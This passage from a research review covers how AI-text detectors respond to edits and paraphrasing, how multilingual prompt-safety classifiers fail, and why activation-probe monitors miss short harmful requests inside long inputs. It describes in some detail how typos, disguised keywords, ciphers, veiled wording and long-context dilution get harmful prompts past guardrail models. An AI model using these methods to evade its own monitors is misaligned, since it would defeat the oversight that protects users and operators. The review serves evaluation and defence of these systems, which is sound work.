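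Inserting invisible characters had the largest effect. It made a detector that averages the log-probabilities of the words respond to the characters themselves. One-sided AUROC on RAID rose from 0.752 to 0.996, but two-sided AUROC was only 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of the edited human texts. On DetectRL, it flagged all 1,440 edited human texts. Running Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT, on a stronger language model made this problem worse. It flagged 2% of these edited human texts with the weaker model and 99.9% with the stronger one, although the stronger model was better at telling unedited human and AI texts apart.

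Few honest writers would be flagged at rates like these. Copying text from a web page can bring in a few invisible characters, but this test inserted so many that almost no sequence of three characters stayed intact. With lighter edits to the RAID texts, such as misspellings, missing articles, British or American spellings and extra paragraph breaks, no detector flagged more than 2% of the human texts. Some of these edits still made detectors miss more AI text. For example, extra paragraph breaks lowered the RoBERTa classifier's recall from 23% to 1%.

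Paraphrasing both raised false alarms and lowered recall. The table shows six of the nine detectors on RAID after one pass through DIPPER.

| Detector | AUROC, unedited | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | Recall, unedited | Recall, paraphrased | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 0.81 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.73 | 69% | 59% | 20% |
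| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| Average log-probability | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.67 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.79 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.65 | 23% | 19% | 7% |

Paraphrasing raised Binoculars' one-sided AUROC but lowered its recall. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the scores of AI texts more alike. This can raise AUROC if AI texts that used to score low now score above most human texts, and still lower recall if fewer AI texts score above the strict threshold.

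Across both collections, one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and edit, and 31 of the increases were statistically significant. None was a significant gain in the two-sided test. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) also reports a detector whose AUROC rose after paraphrasing, but the test left the human text unchanged, so that increase may not be a real improvement either.

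Which language model wrote the text often mattered more than how the text was edited. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.430 on text from MPT, an older model, when MPT picked its words partly at random. That gap of 0.57 is larger than the 0.18 lost to the most damaging edit. Shill and Nandi used English texts collected in 2024, so the figures for current models could be quite different.

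### Short texts

A short text gives a detector less evidence, but the effect varies by detector. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's recall fell from 72% to 32%, but it still flagged about 1% of the human texts. Binoculars stayed stable. RADAR's recall rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts, so a RADAR flag on a 50-word answer is very weak evidence that AI wrote it.

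Higher Ed Dive reported that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, raised its minimum text length from 150 to 300 words in 2023 after finding that results in real use differed from those in its lab. Turnitin said that non-native writers received significantly more false positives only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The company also withholds scores between 1% and 19% to reduce false positives, according to UW-Superior's *Canvas* guide.

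### What text normalization can repair

Normalization converts different ways of writing the same characters into one standard form before the text reaches a detector. Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones, applied a standard Unicode conversion, and reduced repeated spaces to one. They kept the detectors' old thresholds.

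| Edit | Detection after normalization, compared with unedited text |
|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 99–100% |
| Look-alike letters | 86–103% |
| Extra spaces | 90–100% |
| Synonyms or paraphrasing | Not reversible |

Normalization also reduced false alarms. The detector that averages log-probabilities flagged 98% of human texts with invisible characters before normalization and 1% after. DetectRL's look-alike letter edit was harder to repair because it also changed words, and detection recovered to only 16% to 91% of its original level. Normalization can't restore a replaced word because the edited text doesn't show what the original word was.

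Normalization can also cause errors if it changes too much. Shill and Nandi's table of 47 look-alike letters altered 3% of the unedited RAID texts and caused no extra false positives. Unicode's full list of 1,861 entries altered 15% of the texts and raised the false-positive rate of four of the nine detectors. Even the short table would corrupt Russian or Greek, so it suits only English-language detectors. Prompt classifiers face a similar problem with disguised spelling.

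The researchers also tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it, hoping to cancel out earlier edits. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on unedited text fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because paraphrasing masked the differences between human and AI writing.

### Why studies of paraphrasing disagree

Shill and Nandi conclude that a single pass through the paraphrasing model DIPPER no longer hides AI text from most detectors. Two other studies found larger losses for the detector Binoculars.

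*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested detectors on single sentences that a language model wrote and then paraphrased up to three times. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2025) ran 201 AI texts through a commercial tool designed to evade detectors and mixed them with 201 untouched human texts.

| Study | Rewriting | Measure | Binoculars | Trained classifier |
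|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shill and Nandi, RAID | DIPPER, once | Recall at 1% FPR | 74% → 68% | RADAR: 24% → 21% |
| Shill and Nandi, DetectRL | DIPPER, once | Recall at 1% FPR | 73% → 78% | RADAR: 41% → 55% |
| Zha and colleagues | Three rounds, single sentences | One-sided AUROC | 0.579 → 0.428 | RADAR: 0.793 → 0.797 |
| Shportko and Verbitsky | Commercial evasion tool, once | F1 | 0.750 → 0.553 | RoBERTa: 0.759 → 0.659 |

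The strength of the rewriting probably explains much of the disagreement. A tool built to evade detectors should weaken them more than a general paraphraser does, and three rounds of rewriting should weaken them more than one. The effect also depended on the texts, even when the tool was the same. DIPPER lowered the recall of all nine detectors on RAID but raised the recall of five detectors on DetectRL.

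Text length also affects accuracy. Binoculars was close to chance on Zha and colleagues' sentences even before any paraphrasing, so their result mostly shows that Binoculars needs more than one sentence to work well.

The studies also use different measures of performance. In Zha and colleagues' test, RADAR's AUROC looks respectable and didn't fall after paraphrasing, but with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, RADAR caught only 6% of the AI sentences both before and after paraphrasing. Shportko and Verbitsky describe their RoBERTa classifier as showing almost no loss, but its F1 fell by 0.10, about half the drop for Binoculars.

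The studies agree more closely when both the human and the AI text have been paraphrased. In one of Zha and colleagues' tasks, detectors had to tell paraphrased human sentences from paraphrased AI sentences. RADAR's AUROC was 0.633 on this task, compared with 0.793 on the original sentences. In Shill and Nandi's test on RAID, which also paraphrased both kinds of text, RADAR's AUROC fell from 0.874 to 0.79.

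A detector that flags almost everything can also give stable scores after paraphrasing. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier usually still gave AI texts high scores after paraphrasing, but at its default threshold it also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts.

### Non-native and polished writing since 2023

The 2023 comparison of TOEFL and American essays couldn't fully separate the effect of the writers' English from the effects of age and topic. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing manuscripts by non-native writers with the same manuscripts after native speakers had edited them. They used 135,389 pairs from the editing company Wordvice, where one of the researchers works. They treat the roughly 105,000 pairs from 2018 to 2022 as free of AI writing.

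| Detector | Flagged before editing, 2018–2022 | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |

Editing by a native speaker made MAGE less likely to flag a manuscript and Fast-DetectGPT more likely. (Another table in the paper shows changes in the same directions but of somewhat different sizes.) Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes text more predictable, which would raise the scores of detectors that measure predictability. In the 2023 experiment, however, ChatGPT made essays less predictable by enriching their vocabulary. Better English can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on the kind of improvement and the detector.

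The rates are less reliable than the changes in them. Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's scores to run from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, which may be a poor threshold for some detectors. They also tested no AI texts, so a detector that never flagged anything would have looked perfect.

Commercial detectors now make few mistakes on text written without AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found none on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, though with a sample of that size the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%.

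The results changed when Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the old abstracts.

| Version of the 2013–2015 abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstract, polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract, written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions, after a commercial evasion tool | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Detectors are therefore much more likely to flag someone who openly has AI polish their own work than someone who has AI write the whole text and then disguises it. The researchers asked for better prose with at least some changes, so the polishing went beyond correcting grammar.

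Public detectors also flag polished human writing, though less often. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate and had four language models rewrite 1,800 human texts. Binoculars flagged 15% of the rewritten texts and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 31%, compared with 14% and 20% in Shill and Nandi's test. Both caught more than 90% of texts the models wrote from scratch.

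### When a score leads to an accusation

How strongly a flag indicates AI authorship depends on whether honest writers reword or edit their text. Suppose 10% of the essays in a class are AI-written and a teacher uses Binoculars with Shill and Nandi's RAID threshold. If nobody edits, the formula for precision implies that about 89% of flags are correct. If every student puts their essay through the paraphraser, only 35% are. If the teacher uses RADAR on 50-word answers, 12% are correct, barely more than the 10% expected from accusing students at random.

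These figures count students as innocent if they used AI to paraphrase their own drafts. A university that forbids all AI rewriting would consider some of the flags on those students' work correct. Karr and colleagues point out that a score reflects AI's influence on the wording and can't show who came up with the ideas. An accusation should therefore state which use of AI broke the rules, and the score alone can't establish that.

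How reliable a flag is also depends on the detector's label. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram had low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence results. A "human" verdict from another detector is also weak evidence, because many detectors miss a large share of AI text.

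Notes, drafts and a conversation about the work can provide evidence that a detector's score can't. Idaho State University's *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty* repeats Turnitin's guidance that the detector's result should not be the only basis for action against a student.

OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, describes one case in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). It partly upheld the complaint of an international student whose assignment Turnitin had flagged. The university had not asked for drafts, though its own procedures required this, and had not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. It had also recorded an admission of using AI that didn't appear in the interview transcript. OIA told the university to reconsider the case, but accepted its separate finding that the student had received too much help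 from another person.

Courts have also looked at evidence beyond the score. In January 2026, a New York court ruled against Adelphi University in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, the university had broken its own rules and had not properly addressed other detectors' results, which supported the student. The University of Minnesota won a case in which its faculty had themselves judged the exam answers. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the court found substantial evidence for the decision to expel the student.

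## How do prompt classifiers handle other languages, disguised text and harmless look-alikes?

Prompt classifiers tend to make more mistakes in languages with little training data. Many also miss harmful requests when the keywords are misspelled, and some flag a large share of harmless questions that resemble attacks. These errors happen partly because the classifiers learn shortcuts in training.

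### Why accuracy falls outside English

Developers have far more labeled safety data in English than in most other languages, so they often rely on a classifier to apply what it learned from English to those languages. This works best when the underlying language model was trained on plenty of text in the other language and represents the same idea similarly in both.

Prompt classifiers can be less accurate when the underlying language model splits words into fragments. The model usually has a single token for a common English word, but it may split a word from a less familiar language into several pieces that mean little on their own. Bansal and Mishra (2025) suggest in *CREST* that this is why their classifier did worse in Icelandic than in other languages with a Latin alphabet. Icelandic words take many different forms, so the model breaks them into more pieces. Bansal and Mishra didn't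 test this explanation.

Translating the training data can help, but it can also teach a classifier to treat a script as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early version of a classifier trained on data in which only the harmful prompts had been translated. Every training prompt in a non-Latin script was therefore harmful, and the classifier labeled the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" unsafe with near certainty.

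Translation errors can also make test scores less accurate. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate 945 translated prompts from a benchmark called MultiJail. They found notable problems in 11%. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so a classifier that correctly let it through would be marked wrong.

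Even a perfect translation of an English test leaves out harms specific to another culture. It may also include requests that make little sense in that culture, such as one involving American Social Security numbers.

### A test in ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about local concerns that 155 specialists in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. The specialists included doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. One question is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

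GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how a chatbot should behave in that setting. Two other language models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke at least one. The researchers translated the rules and conversations into ten African languages with Google Translate and removed poor translations, which left 2,307 test items.

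They tested 15 models on whether they could spot the violations. The table shows F1 for nine of them.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard, 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard, 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
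| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B (general model) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, 671B (general model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The first four models apply fixed safety categories, so some of their low English scores may come from a mismatch between those categories and the benchmark's rules. PolyGuard's score hardly changes between languages, but it is low in all of them. If half of the conversations break a rule, as the design implies, flagging every conversation would give an F1 of 66.7. PolyGuard scored below that in every setting, and CultureGuard barely reached it when everything was in an African language.

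CultureGuard also missed more violations in English than in African languages, even though its F1 was much higher in English, so its extra mistakes in African languages must have been mostly false alarms.

Keeping the rules in English helped 11 of the 15 models. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost 30 points when the researchers translated the rules as well. A company that serves African users may therefore do better with English rules, though DynaGuard is an exception.

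Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that large general models consistently outperform specialized monitors that take written rules. But when all the text was in an African language, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard beat every general model except DeepSeek.

Error rates with full translation ranged from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja, which had only 39 test items. In English, error rates were higher for politics (6.5%) and for culture and religion (6.3%) than for education (5.3%). The researchers attribute the higher rates to a lack of local knowledge, but the differences are small.

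Some of the loss may come from the translations themselves, since a monitor can't detect a violation that the translation has obscured. For each of four languages, one native speaker checked 20 translated examples. The researchers used those reviews to set a minimum score on an automatic measure of translation quality, and applied that minimum to all ten languages.

### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

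A fall in F1 doesn't show whether the developer should retrain the monitor or repair the test. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes, but they studied whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. Their numbers therefore don't apply to prompt classifiers, though the same method could work for them.

The method is item response theory, which comes from exam scoring. A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and results from many students and questions make it possible to estimate both. Here the chatbots are the students, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The formula is

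P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number into a probability.

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the chatbot is overall, with English as the reference |
| δ | How much safer or less safe that chatbot is in another language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the other language makes all prompts, for all chatbots |
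| τ | How much harder this particular prompt is in that language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones |

Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. In English, where δ, γ and τ are all zero, the chance of a safe response is 88%. In Swahili, the chatbot might be slightly less safe (δ = −0.2) and the language slightly harder (γ = 0.3), which lowers the chance to 82%. If something specific to this prompt adds a τ of 1.5, the chance falls to 50%. Most of that drop comes from the prompt-specific effect, so retraining the chatbot in Swahili may be the wrong fix.

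Raising γ has the same effect as raising τ for every prompt at once, so the researchers needed a way to separate the two. They picked 40 prompts that behaved much the same in every language and kept τ close to zero for those. For most other prompts, they assumed τ was small unless there was clear evidence in the data that it was larger.

The data came from 61 configurations of 16 chatbots, mostly the same models with different randomness settings. Each configuration answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses, and its grades closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample.

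English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all of those based on Grok and DeepSeek. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the request explains little of this, because the researchers found signs of it in only about 2% of the responses they checked. The count of 22 overstates how common the pattern is, since many of the configurations share a model, but a second dataset gave a similar result.

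Developers train prompt classifiers separately from chatbots, so a classifier can be weak in a language where the chatbot behind it is cautious. Grok's result in Bengali therefore doesn't mean that a prompt classifier protects Grok users better in that language.

Prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least data. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, 34% were harder in Swahili, and 17% to 27% were harder in the other seven languages. Prompts about theft and weapons tended to have larger gaps than prompts about abstract harms such as discrimination.

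Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered for some of the most extreme cases. Badly translated prompts had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for well-translated ones. Native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them. Some mentioned American racial slurs or the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the target language. The sample is small, so culture is a plausible but unproven cause.

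The fitted formula had an AUROC of 0.875 when predicting responses in a language left out of the fitting. For a new family of chatbots, its AUROC was 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from simply looking up how often other chatbots had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language.

### Two attempts to close the gap

CREST is a small classifier that Bansal and Mishra trained in 13 languages and intend for use in 100. They built it on XLM-R, a language model that handles all 100, and used XLM-R's internal representations to sort the languages into eight groups. They then trained CREST on one or two data-rich languages from each group, expecting this to help it with the group's other languages too.

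Training on a related language worked about as well as training on the target language. A classifier trained on Hindi had an F1 of 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained classifier did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi. Training on an unrelated language worked less well. Across six Indic languages, the average F1 was 86.3 after training on Hindi and 82.7 after training on Chinese.

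The larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages it had not trained on. However, the researchers machine-translated both the non-English training data and the non-English tests, so the tests contain little local idiom.

CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of naturally collected examples that reflect local norms. The larger version had an F1 of 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4, while another small guardrail model, DuoGuard, had 76.6. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that the translated tests don't reveal this weakness.

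F1 also doesn't show whether a classifier is missing harmful prompts or flagging harmless ones, which matters when interpreting the results for HaloGuard 1.0, a model with versions of 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its developers wrote a harmless counterpart for each type of harmful prompt and translated both into 46 languages, so that the language or script no longer predicts whether a prompt is labeled harmful.

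| Languages | FPR, 0.8B | Harmful prompts missed, 0.8B | FPR, 4B | Harmful prompts missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

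For most language groups, the gap with English has almost disappeared. But in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, the small model flagged about two-thirds of harmless prompts, and the larger one flagged more than half.

The discussion in *HaloGuard 1.0* compares these rates with an average FPR of 4.3% over seven English benchmarks, which makes every group look far worse than English. The 22.1% in the table is probably the fairer comparison, because it seems to come from the same test as the other rows.

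The two worst rates, for the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, may also each describe a single language. The published averages match an average taken over the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark whose only Indic language is Hindi and whose only Southeast Asian language is Thai.

The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% in English. But the share was even lower for the three other groups, where the model did much better. A shortage would also be more likely to cause missed attacks than false alarms. A separate threshold for each language might help, but the published results don't show how well the scores rank prompts in Hindi or Thai.

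### Misspelled and disguised text

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guardrail models and a general model, Mistral, with two different sets of instructions. They used 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, and altered both with changes such as typing errors, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled wording.

For the typing errors, the researchers put one mistake in each keyword, such as a missing letter or a letter from a neighboring key. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that six of the guardrail models missed. In the last column, a prompt counts as missed if any of the kinds of typo tested got it past the model.

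| Guardrail model | Correct spelling | Mixed typos | Worst typo for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 1% | 8% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 3% | 23% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 28% | 50% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 25% | 47% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 28% | 40% | 48% |

The middle column is closer to ordinary typing, and the last column is closer to what happens when someone keeps trying until a prompt gets through. Even the middle column probably overstates the effect of ordinary mistakes, since few people misspell every keyword. But these prompts were unusually blunt, and the researchers warn that models may do worse on subtler ones.

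Granite Guardian's low miss rates come with false alarms. Unlike the other models, the Granite models often flagged safe prompts that contained typos. They did the same with safe prompts that contained disguised keywords, which suggests that they had learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm. They could therefore block safe prompts from people who type carelessly or are still learning English.

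In at least one case, deliberately disguised keywords got past most of the other models more often than typos did. Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded model in the study, missed 30% of unsafe prompts when the researchers chose the most effective disguise for each. All 15 systems consistently failed on encoded requests. The researchers think the models' safety training included few ciphers. Many general-purpose models can decode ciphers, so a chatbot may be able to decode a request that its monitor cannot.

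Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the prompts in veiled wording by hand, because automatic methods often changed the meaning. They list veiled wording among the simple changes that can get past most guardrail models. Spelling correction and text normalization could undo some typos and disguises, but not veiled wording.

Training on disguised text can help with familiar disguises. HaloGuard's developers applied the same disguises to harmful and harmless prompts so that a disguise alone would not indicate harm, but they didn't report how much this helped. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three prompt-injection detectors that caught between 97% and 99% of disguised attacks. The training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so the result doesn't show how the detectors would handle new ones.

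### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

A hard-benign input is a harmless item that resembles a harmful one in wording, topic or format. Someone who asks how to protect a chatbot from prompt injection, for example, may use many of the same words as an attacker.

PIDS-Bench tests seven detectors on such prompts. Shire and Kim trained three of them on 27,093 examples: a simple classifier that counts words and two-word phrases, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. The other four were ready-made. ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI are prompt-injection detectors, while Shire and Kim class Prompt-Guard-2 and Llama Guard 3 1B as broader safety classifiers.

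The hard-benign set has 1,472 prompts. The researchers took 872 from three public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, choosing them for topics such as security and system prompts, and wrote the other 600 themselves. A second person relabeled 200 of the prompts without seeing the original labels and disagreed only once about whether a prompt was harmless.

The results in the table use a threshold of 0.5, or the model's verdict if the model doesn't produce a usable score. Results for the three detectors trained for the study are averages over five training runs.

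| Detector | F1, held-out test | FPR, public look-alikes | FPR, written look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31% | 48% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46% | 48% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.966 | 46% | 33% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8% | 41% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 83% | 77% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.569 | 24% | 10% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.539 | 10% | 22% |

DeBERTa-v3 flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts in the held-out test but 31% of the public harmless look-alikes. Its excellent F1 did not reveal this problem because the held-out test contained few look-alikes.

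The two broader classifiers flagged fewer look-alikes overall, and Shire and Kim suggest this is because training specifically on injections causes over-blocking. But the broader classifiers also caught fewer than half of the attacks, so they flagged fewer prompts of both kinds. ProtectAI, a specialized injection detector, flagged the smallest share of the public look-alikes while still catching 86% of attacks.

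### Why a new threshold doesn't solve the problem

The researchers tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the held-out test and a false positive rate of 10% or less on the public look-alikes. At an F1 of at least 0.95, the lowest average false positive rate was 23% for DeBERTa-v3, 24% for the word-count classifier and 28% for DistilBERT. They did not run this search on the ready-made detectors' results for the public look-alikes, so the finding doesn't rule out a better detector.

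Moving the threshold helps so little because many hard-benign prompts score very high. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 63% of them a score of 0.1 or lower and 32% a score of 0.9 or higher, leaving few in between. A threshold high enough to clear the second group would also make the detector miss many attacks.

Some errors come from individual words. The security-related terms that the word-count classifier weighted most heavily toward an attack included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system", which are also common in honest questions about AI security. The classifier gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. A keyword filter included for comparison caught only 3.5% of attacks but flagged 23% of the hard-benign prompts.

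Sentence form also affected DeBERTa-v3, which flagged 59% of the public look-alikes that contained phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 25% of the rest. The source of the prompt had a further, smaller effect. The detector flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but 18% and 5% of those from the other two collections. Its training data included reworded prompts from those two and nothing from LMSYS, so the difference fits the pattern in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests. The collections also differ in content, so familiarity may not be the only reason.

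### Training on look-alikes

An obvious remedy is to add hard-benign prompts to the training data. Shire and Kim added 419 that were similar to, but not copied from, the ones they had written for the test, and retrained both small language models.

| Detector | Written look-alikes: before | Written look-alikes: after | Public look-alikes: before | Public look-alikes: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
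| DeBERTa-v3 | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

False alarms almost vanished on the written prompts. On the public prompts, they barely changed for DeBERTa-v3, and DistilBERT's improvement varied too much across the five training runs to be reliable. A developer who tested only on the written prompts would have thought the problem was solved.

Adding more of the same examples is unlikely to help, because results on the public prompts were about the same with 100 added examples as with 419. Adding public prompts to the training data might work better, but the researchers didn't try it.

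HaloGuard's training data applied this remedy on a much larger scale, with about 156,000 harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. The counterparts cover the same subjects in contexts such as law, history, medicine and journalism. The model's false positive rate averaged 4.3% on the seven English benchmarks, but its developers didn't train a version without the counterparts, so the counterparts' effect on that rate is unknown.

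The developers also reviewed 1,420 cases in which their model disagreed with an English benchmark's label. They judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts with the wrong label, such as a request for a joke about men, but that 97% of the apparent false alarms were the model's mistakes. They applied the policy they had used to train the model, so some of the supposed labeling errors may only reflect differences between that policy and the benchmark's rules.

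### Specialist subjects and formats

PIDS-Bench also covers medical, legal and financial text and computer code, with 250 harmless examples and 250 attacks in each field. The harmless examples came from public collections, and a language model wrote the attacks using each field's vocabulary.

| Field | DistilBERT: recall | DistilBERT: FPR | Word-count classifier: recall | Word-count classifier: FPR |
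|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100.0% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks in code, and both detectors flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal texts. DistilBERT would therefore give a coding assistant too little protection, and either detector would interrupt a law firm's work too often. DistilBERT's overall F1 of 0.889 across the four fields doesn't distinguish between these problems. Its results for law and code also varied widely between training runs, so its exact error rates in those fields are uncertain.

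Formatting can make false alarms more common. The researchers took 333 of the hard-benign prompts and reformatted each in three ways. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 72% of them when they were inside JSON, a format that software tools use to exchange data, 80% when they were surrounded by other text, and 92% when they had an opening that resembled a system prompt. These prompts already looked like attacks, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the classifier would flag ordinary text in the same formats.

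The everyday false-positive rate (FPR) depends on how often harmless look-alikes occur, so these rates, like those from other deliberately difficult tests, don't estimate it. If 1% of the harmless requests to a general chatbot resembled the public look-alikes, and DeBERTa-v3 flagged the rest at its held-out rate of 1.2%, its overall FPR would be about 1.5%. For an assistant that answers questions about AI security, where perhaps half of the harmless requests resemble the look-alikes, it would be about 16%.

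## Why do monitors that read a model's activations miss harm in long inputs?

An activation probe can score every token, but a system that allows or blocks whole inputs has to combine those scores into one, a step called pooling. If the probe averages the scores, a short harmful request in a long document hardly changes the result. If it keeps only the highest score, one misjudged token can set off a false alarm, and a long harmless document is more likely to contain one.

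### From token scores to one score

A linear probe gives each token j a score s_j. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three common kinds of pooling. Last-token pooling uses only the final token, and mean pooling averages over all of them. Attention pooling is also an average, but the probe learns how much each token should count:

pooled score = Σ e^(a_j) s_j / Σ e^(a_j),

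where a_j is a learned measure of how relevant token j is.

Suppose a monitor scores each token and flags a prompt when the mean score is above 0. A harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score +10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt with 900 other tokens, the mean is (1,000 − 900)/1,000 = +0.1, so the monitor flags it. With 900,000 other tokens, the mean is (1,000 − 900,000)/900,100, or about −1, and the monitor misses the request. A lower threshold wouldn't help, because the request raises the mean by only about 0.001 from the −1 the document would score without it, far less than the likely differences between harmless documents.

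Attention pooling delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. If a_j is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as an ordinary one. In the short prompt, the request then gets 94% of the total weight and the pooled score is +9.4. In the long document, the request's share falls to 1.6% and the score to −0.8.

Taking a maximum avoids dilution. If the probe averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest average, the score is +10 at either length.

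### The cost of taking the maximum

A document of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate windows of ten tokens. If each window of a harmless document misfires independently once in 100,000 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^90,000 ≈ 59%.

| Length of harmless input | Windows | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 tokens | 1,000 | 1.0% |
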